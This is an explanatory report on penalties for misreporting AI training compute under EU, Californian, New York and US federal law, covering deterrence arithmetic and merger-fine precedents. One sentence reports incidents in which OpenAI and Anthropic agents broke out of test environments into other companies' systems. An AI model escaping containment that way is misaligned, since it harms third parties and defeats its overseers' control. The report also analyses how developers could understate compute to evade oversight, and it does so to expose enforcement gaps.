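# Penalties for misreporting training compute, and whether they deter it

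## What developers must report about training compute, and how a report can be false

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Totals for large models are written as powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros. Under some governments' laws, a developer whose model passes a set total, called a compute threshold, must test the model, publish documents about it or notify an authority. The developer is usually the only party that knows the true total, so these laws depend heavily on honest reporting, which penalties for misreporting are meant to encourage.

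Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the main case for using training compute as a regulatory measure. Models with more training compute tend to be more capable, developers can estimate the total before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud companies can in principle check it. Heim and Koessler call it an imperfect proxy for risk and want regulators to use it as an initial filter, followed by closer tests of the model. Even a small understatement can therefore do serious damage, because a model wrongly reported as below the threshold can avoid the later tests too.

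### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of operations performed in training, whereas a chip's speed is the number it can perform per second. Heim and Koessler illustrate the difference with the Nvidia A100, an older AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. One A100 running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer the formula C = N × L × H × U for a whole training run, where N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip, and U the utilisation, meaning the average share of peak speed that the chips reach.

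Suppose a developer runs 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 50% utilisation. The Commission puts the peak speed of an H100 at 989 trillion FLOP per second, and 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is

10,000 × 7,776,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

This run passes 10^25 FLOP, the main EU threshold, on about day 24. It would need about 234 days to reach 10^26, California's threshold. The total also depends on utilisation, which outsiders cannot easily see. With the same chips and dates, a developer that claimed 13% utilisation would report just under 10^25 FLOP.

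A developer can also calculate training compute from the model's design. For many language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text the model trains on). One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

Deciding which operations to count is harder than adding them up. For its main threshold, the Commission wants developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used for fine-tuning (the further training that follows the main run) and for generating private synthetic data, even data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers need not count compute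 for safety tests, failed experiments, a separate reward model, or the larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns by distillation. The Commission warns that this list may change. California's definition covers the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but it lists no exclusions and does not mention synthetic data. An honest developer could therefore get different totals for the same model under the two laws.

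Heim and Koessler thought it impractical to count compute used after the main training run, known as pre-training. They wrote that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew, excluding one small robotics model. That evidence is from 2024 and is probably out of date. Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim, wrote a 2025 study for the Commission's research service, also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*. They recommend counting all computation that directly changes the parameters of the deployed model. They observe that newer training methods have blurred the boundary around pre-training, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models that had shared details of how it divided its compute.

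### Which duties depend on the figure

| Rule | Threshold | What the developer does with the figure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose AI models | 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | Keeps it on file and gives it on request |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Files it with the Commission |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 operations | Classified itself, then reported on its work |
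| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Only classifies itself |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 operations | Only classifies itself |

The lower EU threshold is a rule of thumb for deciding which models are general-purpose. The Commission generally counts a model if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that took 10^24 FLOP but can only transcribe speech does not count, while a smaller model with unusually broad abilities can. The provider (the AI Act's term for whoever places the model on the EU market) of a model that crosses the threshold must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, if asked. It does not have to file a compute figure just because the model crossed this threshold.

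The EU's voluntary code of practice, which providers can use to show compliance, comes with a *Model Documentation Form* on which they record training compute. The AI Office can ask for the number to two significant figures, and national authorities can ask for its order of magnitude. Companies that build products on the model do not receive it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of free and open-source models may be exempt from keeping this documentation, unless the model carries systemic risk. An exempt provider may therefore have no number on file when asked for it.

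Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk have heavier duties. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having high-impact capabilities, and so as belonging to this category, unless the provider can show otherwise. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. *Article 52* also requires it to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider knows that it will.

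The article itself requires only the information necessary to show that the model meets the condition. In its guidelines, which do not bind providers but set out how it will enforce the Act, the Commission also asks for a compute estimate in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and a description of the method. Companies allocate chips before a large run starts, so the Commission expects them to make the estimate before then, and to keep monitoring their usage if the estimate is below the threshold. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

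Only providers above the threshold file a report. A provider that puts its total at 9 × 10^24 FLOP sends the Commission nothing, so the Commission has no figure to check. Even the strictest of these regimes therefore starts with developers classifying themselves.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. According to Heim and Koessler, companies above it had to notify the federal government of ongoing or planned development, report how they protected the model's weights (the trained parameters), and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Their summary does not list the compute figure among the items companies had to report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

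The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adopted the same threshold, defining a frontier model as a foundation model, one with broad training data and general uses, trained with more than 10^26 operations. The statute uses compute to determine which developers it covers, but nowhere requires them to file or publish a compute figure. Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report with its website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large frontier developer, one with yearly revenue above 500 million dollars, must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. In addition, it must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of frontier models.

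The legislators seem to have recognized the weakness. They told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to aim for definitions that parties other than the developer can verify.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The state has since amended the act, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that revenue has replaced compute as the test for a "large" frontier developer. Those companies will file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* lists the statement's contents as the company's identity, contact details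 and, for privately held companies, ownership, and does not list compute either.

### Four ways a report can be false

A developer can give a figure that is too low, leave out computation that counts, notify late or never, or give a misleading answer to an authority's question.

The simplest kind of false report gives a figure below the true total, perhaps by understating utilisation. A developer might do this even if the false figure stays above the 10^25 threshold. When a provider notifies, it may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission has said it will consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold when it judges that argument. Suppose the developer with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP reports 1.2 × 10^25, a gap far outside the 30% error that the guidelines allow. It has notified on time and has a better chance of escaping the other duties. If the Commission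 accepts the argument and later learns that the information was incorrect, it can reverse its decision.

A report may be false even if every number in it is correct, because it leaves out some of the compute. If a main run uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning adds 14%, the highest share Heim and Koessler give, the true total is about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the 10^25 threshold, so the provider must notify the Commission. If the provider counts only the main run, it appears to have no such duty. Fraud is hard to tell from honest confusion here, because the Commission gives a general rule with examples and no complete list of what counts.

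When a developer fails to notify, the authority has no document to examine, so Erben and colleagues treat checking declared figures and searching for undeclared training runs as separate problems. Whether a notification is late depends on when the developer knew its model would cross the threshold. The cluster of 10,000 chips crosses 10^25 on day 24, but its owner could have calculated the final total when it set the chips aside. On the Commission's reading, the two weeks run from that estimate, so a notification on day 30 is late, even though the model crossed the threshold only about a week before. California requires no such notification, and the nearest equivalent is failing to publish a transparency report. If a large frontier developer wrongly places its model below 10^26 and publishes nothing, its violation is the failure to publish. The state separately bans materially false statements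 about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, and a large developer's compliance with its own framework. A false compute figure would probably fall under that ban only if a court took it to be a statement about one of those things.

Misleading answers are mainly an issue in the EU, where the Commission can request information under Article 91 of the AI Act. It may ask any provider of a general-purpose AI model for documentation or anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must specify the information, set a deadline and indicate the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. A provider remains fully responsible for replies its lawyers send on its behalf. A reply can mislead even if its number is true, as when a provider asked for its cumulative total gives only the pre-training compute without labelling it as such. Under Article 101, the Commission can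 fine a provider for a bad reply separately from any breach of the duty to notify. A developer that has failed to report a large model must therefore either disclose it when asked or commit a second offence.

Training a smaller model is lawful and is not misreporting. A developer may stop at 9 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid the extra duties. It may also distil a small model from a large one and leave out the parent's compute, which the Commission expressly permits. Heim and Koessler are not very worried about smaller runs, because less compute generally means a less capable and so less risky model. Distillation weakens this argument, but the problem there is a gap in the counting rules rather than a false report.

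### When a false report pays

A developer that thinks only about money will report honestly if lying costs more, on average, than it brings in. Let G be the gain from underreporting, the money value of the duties, delay and scrutiny that a false figure avoids. Let S be the sanction, everything the developer loses if an authority punishes it, including fines and lost access to a market. Let p be the probability of punishment, the chance that the authority detects the false figure, proves it and imposes the sanction. The penalties deter if

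p × S > G.

The left side is the expected sanction. Dividing both sides by S shows that lying loses money whenever p is above G / S, the break-even probability. Some companies would report honestly even if p were zero, so the condition matters for the others.

In a hypothetical example, a false figure saves a developer 20 million euros and the sanction is 200 million, so lying breaks even when the probability of punishment, p, is 10%. If the authority detects one false figure in four, proves half of the cases it detects, and punishes every case it proves, p is 12.5%. The expected sanction is then 25 million euros, and the developer loses 5 million on average by lying. If the authority can prove only a third of the cases it detects, p falls to about 8.3% and the expected sanction to about 16.7 million. The developer then gains about 3.3 million euros on average by lying, even though the sanction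 is the same size.

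## EU fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information

In the EU, the fine for a false compute figure comes from Article 101 of the AI Act, which applies only to providers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission, rather than a national regulator, imposes the fine. The article is clear about the maximum fine but less clear about which false figures it covers.

### How large the fine can be

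In the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, the maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies above a turnover of 500 million euros, and a provider with a turnover of 10 billion risks up to 300 million. A provider with a turnover of 100 million risks up to 15 million, or 15% of its turnover, and a start-up with no sales risks the same amount. An AI start-up can raise billions from investors before it sells much, and for such a company 15 million is a small cost. It is also less than the 20 million euros that the developer in the earlier example saved by giving a false figure.

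Article 101 ties the maximum fine to turnover in the "preceding" financial year but does not specify what that year precedes. In competition cases the Commission uses the year before its decision, and if it does the same here, delay raises the maximum for a growing company. If a provider lied when its turnover was 1 billion euros, and its turnover had reached 8 billion by the year before the decision, the maximum would be 240 million euros instead of 30 million. It is also unclear whose turnover counts when a larger group owns the developer. Competition law counts the whole group's, and the Commission would probably argue for the same rule.

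The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. If a company's internal records showed 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP but its notification gave 1.2 × 10^25, that would be strong evidence of intent. Leaving out fine-tuning compute looks more like negligence, because the Commission's guidelines tell providers to count it. A provider that took proper care and still got the number wrong should not be fined, and the guidelines allow a 30% error in estimates.

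When setting a fine within the maximum, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and whether the fine is proportionate and appropriate. It must also take into account commitments the provider made to the Commission or under a code of practice. Fines must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Article 101 does not list the provider's financial gain as a factor, whereas Article 99, which covers most other fines under the AI Act, mentions financial benefits gained and losses avoided. The Commission could still consider the gain when it assesses whether a fine is dissuasive, but Article 101 does not require it to, so S is not tied to G in the condition p × S > G.

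Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which build up until a company complies, only in the sentence about setting amounts. The paragraph that gives the Commission its power to penalise providers mentions only fines. On that wording, a provider that delays answering a question about compute risks one fine at the end but no daily charge during the delay. The provider can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

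### The 1% fine in Article 99(5)

Commentators often quote a lower maximum fine for false information, 1% of turnover or 7.5 million euros, from Article 99(5). That article covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to national authorities or to notified bodies, the independent organisations that check some high-risk products before sale. Mondaq, a legal news site, applies the 1% maximum to providers of AI systems, meaning finished products such as a recruitment tool, and the 3% maximum to providers of the general-purpose models inside them. Applying Article 99(5) to a misreported compute figure therefore understates the maximum fine threefold for a large provider and twofold for a small one.

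National authorities may also want the compute figure. According to the European Commission, they can ask the AI Office to request information from a model provider on their behalf. The request then comes from the Commission, so Article 101 covers a false reply. Article 99(5) could still apply to a company that sells both a model and a high-risk product built on it, if it gave a national authority a false compute figure while answering questions about the product.

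The AI Act is unusually strict on model providers that give false information. The EU's merger rules cap fines at 1% of turnover for false information and 10% for completing a merger without permission. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, caps them at 1% for false information and 6% for breaking its main rules. Article 101 of the AI Act sets the same 3% cap for both kinds of offence.

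### Which false figures Article 101 covers

Article 101(1) lists four grounds for a fine, and a false compute figure has to fall under one of the first two. Point (a) covers breaches of the Act's relevant provisions, and point (b) covers withheld, incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Point (c) covers failing to take a measure the Commission has requested under Article 93, such as withdrawing a model, and point (d) covers refusing access for an evaluation.

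A false reply to a request under Article 91 is the clearest case. Point (b) applies to a provider that has failed to comply with such a request "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information".

It is less clear whether the fine covers a false figure in an Article 52 notification, because the provider sends the notification without a request. On a wide reading, the clause on "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" covers any false information a provider gives the Commission. On a narrow reading, it covers only information given in reply to a request. The wide reading has some support in the grammar, since the clause follows an "or" and doesn't itself mention a request. It also avoids the odd result that a lie in a formal notification is safer than the same lie in a reply.

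The narrow reading has more support. Article 91 requires each request to warn of the fines for false information, while Article 52 contains no such warning. The Commission's own summary of Article 101, which is not legally binding, refers to providers that do not properly provide "requested information or documents". The EU merger rules list false notifications and false replies as separate offences, which shows that EU legislators know how to cover both. The Court of Justice also held in *Könecke* (1984) that a penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. A provider's lawyers would rely on that case and would probably win on point (b).

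Point (a) fills much of the gap, as the table shows.

| What the provider does | Ground for a fine | How secure it is |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a false figure in reply to an Article 91 request | (b) | Secure |
| Never notifies a model above 10^25 FLOP | (a), breach of Article 52 | Secure |
| Notifies late | (a), breach of Article 52 | Secure if the Commission can show when the provider knew |
| Records a false figure in its technical documentation | (a), breach of Article 53 | Fairly secure, unless the provider is exempt |
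| Notifies on time with a false figure that is still above 10^25 | (a) or (b) | Doubtful |

Most serious underreporting falls in the second row. A provider that hides a model from the Commission breaks the duty to notify, and probably also the heavier duties that Article 55 sets for models with systemic risk. Point (a) covers both. Underreporting can also breach the documentation duty, because the Act requires providers to record the computational resources used in training.

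The last row shows the main weakness. The developer that used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 1.2 × 10^25 could argue that it did everything the Act itself required. Article 52 requires it to send the information needed to show that its model meets the condition for systemic risk, and the lower figure is enough to show that. Only the non-binding guidelines ask for a compute figure. The Commission would reply that false information cannot satisfy the Act. Its case is stronger if the developer used the low figure to argue that its model poses no systemic risk, because Article 52 requires a provider to substantiate that argument. But if the Commission accepted the argument, the developer could also claim that it owed no Article 55 duties until the Commission changed its mind.

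The Commission can avoid most of this by asking for the number again. After each notification, it could send an Article 91 request for total training compute, broken down by stage. A provider that had lied would then have to correct the figure or repeat the lie in a form that point (b) clearly covers. The Commission could also send the question to companies that have notified nothing. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can ask the Commission to send such a request if it needs the information for its work. This would not resolve the doubt about false figures given without a formal request. Article 91 lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before sending a request, and on the narrow reading it is doubtful whether point (b) covers a false figure given in that dialogue, just as it is for one in a notification.

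### Whether several fines can add up

A developer that fails to notify the Commission of a model and then lies when asked about it has committed at least two infringements. If the 3% maximum covers the whole case, the lie may add almost nothing to the fine, because the failure to notify could already justify the maximum. If each infringement has its own maximum, the lie doubles the largest possible fine, from 300 million to 600 million euros for a developer with a turnover of 10 billion euros.

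Article 101 of the AI Act does not specify whether the Commission can fine a company separately for a false reply and a missing notification. It refers to "fines" in the plural and, unlike the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has no rule capping the total for linked operations at the maximum for the most serious infringement. Merger cases suggest that fines can add up. In 2014 the Commission fined Marine Harvest, a Norwegian fish farming company, 10 million euros for failing to notify a takeover and another 10 million for completing it without clearance. The company argued that this punished it twice for the same conduct, but the Court of Justice upheld both fines in 2020. A false reply and a missing notification are more clearly separate, since they involve different acts on different days.

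The Commission would still have to keep the total fine proportionate, and no court has yet interpreted Article 101. A reasonable estimate would use one maximum fine as the base case and treat a second as possible.

### How a case runs

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

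A case will usually begin with a request for information. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92, using its own staff or independent experts. It can demand access to the model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and to everything the provider's own employees can access. The Commission must specify the technical means of access and the deadline, and it can require the provider to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity.

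These powers are less useful for checking compute than they seem. Evaluators with full access to a language model's weights can count its parameters, but they would struggle to tell whether it was trained on 5 trillion tokens or 6 trillion. For a model with 300 billion parameters, the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP in the first case and 1.08 × 10^25 in the second. The hosting infrastructure is no better evidence, because the provider may have trained the model elsewhere, on rented chips. The most useful evidence is the training logs and the bills for computing time. The list of types of access is open-ended, so the Commission might be able to demand these as part of an evaluation. But an Article 91 request is simpler, and a provider that sent forged logs in reply would clearly fall under point (b).

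The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the EU market. It must first make a prima facie finding of an infringement, based on evidence that appears sufficient before a full investigation. The case must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A wrong compute figure alone would not meet that test, but an undeclared model with dangerous capabilities might. The lost sales could then exceed the fine. A provider that earns 1 billion euros a year from a model in the EU would lose about 2.7 million for each day off the market, or 300 million after about 110 days. That equals the maximum fine for a provider with a turnover of 10 billion.

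Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing, which the Commission can extend if the provider gives good reasons. The reply can be up to 50 pages, plus annexes for evidence. The implementing regulation requires the reply to be correct, complete and not misleading, but point (a) of Article 101 punishes breaches of the AI Act, and this duty is in a separate regulation. Whether point (b) covers a false compute figure repeated in the reply is therefore as unclear as whether it covers one in a notification.

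The provider can see the documents that the findings cite, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file, under confidentiality terms. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosing it would harm the party that supplied it more than it would help the defence. This could matter to a cloud company that hands over a customer's usage records.

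The Commission closes a case if it finds no grounds for a fine, but it can reopen the case if it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, such as a false compute figure.

The Commission has five years from the conduct, such as a false reply, to impose a fine. For continuing or repeated conduct, the five years start when it stops. Certain steps in an investigation, such as a request for documents or the opening of proceedings, restart the five years, but the Commission must decide within ten years, plus any time during which a court case suspends the clock. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and that period can also restart.

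A failure to notify should count as a continuing breach, so the five-year limitation period would not begin until the provider notified. The implementing regulation does not settle how to treat a false figure in a notification. If sending it is a single act, the Commission can no longer fine the provider after five years, unless it has taken a step in the meantime. If the breach lasts until the provider corrects the figure, the period starts only then.

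### The first requests for information

The Commission first used these powers in August 2026, and the best-supported date is Monday 24 August. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that cannot be right, because Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week, citing Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had a spokesman's confirmation the same day. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, which Boursorama's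 *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quoted on 1 September.

More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. One set concerned safety and security: how developers protect their models against theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. The other set went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

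No public description of the Commission's requests mentions training compute, but the Commission has not published the requests themselves, so they may include a question about it. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. If any of those providers gave compute figures in that dialogue, the doubt about point (b) applies to them too.

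According to Mätzler, the requests were titled "Simple request for information". The word "simple" could mislead a provider. Mondaq explains that, for some AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, a company does not have to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a false answer. Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction and requires the provider to supply what the Commission asks for. Euractiv nevertheless reports that a provider that ignores a request can expect a second one before any fine. Ignoring the first request may therefore be safer than answering it falsely, although a company that says nothing about its compute will attract attention.

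Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that all the companies had replied by November (DN, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press (ECO, 2026, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*). That is a bad sign for compute reporting, because an undeclared training run has no direct victim who might go public, as a cyberattack does.

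Uuk also describes an open letter in which several civil society groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check providers' declarations, including those on compute use. The AI Office has a small staff for such work. At the end of July it had 145 people, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission had asked for 38 more. Soares also reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it fined Google 890 million euros under another law.

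There is no public report of a fine under Article 101 up to early December 2026, which is unsurprising because the power to impose one began only four months earlier. The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act suggests that fines will come slowly. According to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, the Commission has supervised large platforms since April 2023 and has reached 20 preliminary findings of an infringement. It has fined AliExpress 550 million euros, Temu 200 million and X 120 million. The Commission defends its record by saying that its decisions must survive in court and that it wants better services more than penalties. Some of the other cases are still open, so three in 20 may understate how often a preliminary finding leads to a fine. Still, a developer estimating p should not assume that one will.

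### How the Commission has punished false statements in merger cases

The best evidence on the size of a fine comes from merger control, which closely resembles compute reporting because the regulator relies on what the company files. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Commission and answer its questions, and the Commission can fine them up to 1% of turnover for false information. It fined Facebook under this power in 2017, General Electric in 2019 and Sigma-Aldrich in 2021.

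When Facebook notified the Commission of its purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, it said that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. It repeated this in reply to a request for information. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced new terms of service that included linking its users' phone numbers with Facebook accounts. The Commission found that the matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. It fined the company 110 million euros, split equally between the false notification and the false reply, and took Facebook's admission of the infringement into account when setting the fine. The approval of the merger stood because it had not depended on the false statement.

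General Electric notified the European Commission of its purchase of LM Wind, a maker of turbine blades, in January 2017 and said it was developing no offshore turbine more powerful than its existing 6 megawatt model. The Commission learned from a third party that the company was already offering customers a 12 megawatt turbine. General Electric withdrew the notification, filed a corrected one and won approval that March. Two years later the Commission fined it 52 million euros.

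The German company Merck bought Sigma-Aldrich, a supplier of laboratory chemicals, in 2015. To win approval, the companies agreed to sell part of Sigma-Aldrich's business to a competitor. Sigma-Aldrich did not disclose a research project called iCap, which was closely linked to that business and should have been included in the sale. The Commission again learned about the omission from a third party. In 2021 it found three infringements and fined Sigma-Aldrich 7.5 million euros in total.

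The table sets each fine against a rough estimate of the maximum, based on the companies' published sales and average exchange rates.

| Case | Fine | Maximum for one infringement | Fine as a share of that maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2017 | 110 million euros | about 250 million | about 44% |
| General Electric, 2019 | 52 million euros | about 1 billion | about 5% |
| Sigma-Aldrich, 2021 | 7.5 million euros | about 175 million, on Merck's sales | about 4% |

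Facebook's fine as a share of the maximum falls to 22% if each of its two infringements has its own maximum. Sigma-Aldrich's share rises to roughly a third if the maximum depends on the company's own sales before the takeover. Even with these adjustments, the fines were well below the maximum. A model provider with a turnover of 10 billion euros would face a maximum of 300 million euros. Its fine would be about 15 million at General Electric's share and about 132 million at Facebook's original share.

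Three cases are too few to predict a fine, but a false compute figure might attract a larger one. The Commission might see it as more serious than Facebook's statement, which did not change the outcome of its case, because a figure below 10^25 lets a provider avoid the duties altogether. The Sigma-Aldrich case gives reason to doubt this, because Sigma-Aldrich's omission did change the terms of the approval, yet the company received the smallest of the three fines.

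Underreported compute would also be harder to prove. Whether Facebook could match the accounts and whether General Electric was developing a larger turbine were yes-or-no questions, but a provider accused of underreporting can argue about which operations count. The Commission also didn't discover the falsehood itself in any of the three cases. Facebook's came out when WhatsApp changed its terms, and the other two came from third parties. General Electric had to show its new turbine to customers to sell it, whereas a developer can sell access to a model for years without telling any customer how much compute was used to train it. The people who know are mostly the developer's own engineers and its cloud supplier, which is why the AI Office's new whistleblower channel matters.

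## US federal penalties: the Defense Production Act and false statements

For about a year, until January 2025, the US government used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, to make AI developers report large training runs. The Act's maximum penalty for ignoring the requirement was a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. A developer that gives a false compute figure now faces more risk under the general law against lying to federal agencies, which also covers figures given voluntarily.

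### How a 1950 statute came to cover training runs

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to organise industry for the Korean War. Later presidents have used it for purposes as varied as missile production and baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Section 705 of the Act (in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*) lets the president demand reports from any person, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. In 2003 Congress specified that this power includes collecting information to study whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) holds the power by delegation and uses it to send companies compulsory surveys.

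Executive Order 14110 directed Commerce to use the survey power to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. It also required reports from anyone who owned or acquired a very large computing cluster. On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developers of such models. In September 2024 it proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would have replaced the single survey with a permanent quarterly reporting requirement.

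BIS had to connect the reporting requirement to national defence because section 705 covers only information needed to administer the Act. It argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI, so the government needs to know which models exist and how reliable and secure they are. A developer facing prosecution could argue that requiring quarterly safety reports regulates a new industry rather than studying an established one. This defence would probably fail because section 705 gives the president wide discretion over what information is "necessary or appropriate". But courts resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and no court has ruled on this use of the Act.

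### What developers would have reported each quarter

The proposed rule would have applied to any US person or company that conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned to conduct one within six months. Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, points out that intent alone would have triggered the duty to report. Developers would have emailed BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October. A notice sent on April 15 would have had to cover everything planned until October 15.

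BIS would then have sent questions, which the developer would have had 30 days to answer. The developer would have had 14 days to resubmit an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to a request for clarification. The questions had to cover training activities, ownership and protection of the model's weights, and red-teaming results. They did not have to cover training compute, although the list of topics was open-ended and BIS could have asked about it. The rule also had no procedure for correcting a figure that was complete but wrong.

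Clusters had a separate threshold of 10^20 operations per second at peak speed, with fast networking between the machines. That is about 101,000 Nvidia H100s, using the European Commission's figure for the chip. At 50% utilisation, such a cluster would pass 10^26 operations in about 23 days. Since the duty to report fell on whoever possessed the cluster, a cloud company's report could have exposed a customer's undeclared run. But this check did not cover smaller clusters that could still reach 10^26 operations. A cluster of 40,000 H100s, well below the cluster threshold, would do so in about 59 days at the same utilisation.

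AI training consists largely of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. The rule counted each such step as two operations, so a developer could not halve its total by counting the step as one. The rule also defined training to include fine-tuning, but the threshold applied to a single "training run", defined as any process by which a model learns from data. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and another 14% of that in fine-tuning would have used about 1.03 × 10^26 in total, but could argue that these were two runs, both under the threshold. The rule did not mention synthetic data and allowed no margin of error for estimates.

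BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds and that together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year on reporting. A company that had reported once and then had nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row, but the rule's text did not require the same confirmation from companies that had never reported. Like the EU's duty to notify, the rule depended on developers classifying themselves.

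### The penalty in section 705

Under Section 705, anyone who willfully does what the section or a rule made under it forbids, or who "willfully fails" to do what they require, can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. Congress raised the maximum fine from $1,000 in 1992. Pratt's Government Contracting Law Report (2024) gives the same penalty for violating the proposed rule.

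A company that violates section 705 of the Defense Production Act can be fined up to 200,000 dollars, although section 705 itself sets a maximum of 10,000. The general federal law on fines, 18 U.S.C. 3571, sets the higher limit for companies convicted of an offence that carries up to a year in prison, and a limit of 100,000 dollars for individuals. These limits replace a lower one in another statute unless that statute expressly opts out, and section 705 does not. A bill now in Congress would raise section 705's maximum to 100,000 dollars, which is still below the general limit for companies. For a company with yearly revenue of 10 billion dollars, a fine of 200,000 dollars is 0.002% of revenue, while the maximum EU fine is 3%.

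Under the Act, a company that refuses to answer can face heavier penalties. The government can subpoena the records and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, and a company that still refuses is in contempt. Courts can fine it daily until it complies, and the statute sets no upper limit on these fines. The fines make prolonged silence expensive, but they don't penalize a company that promptly gives a false answer.

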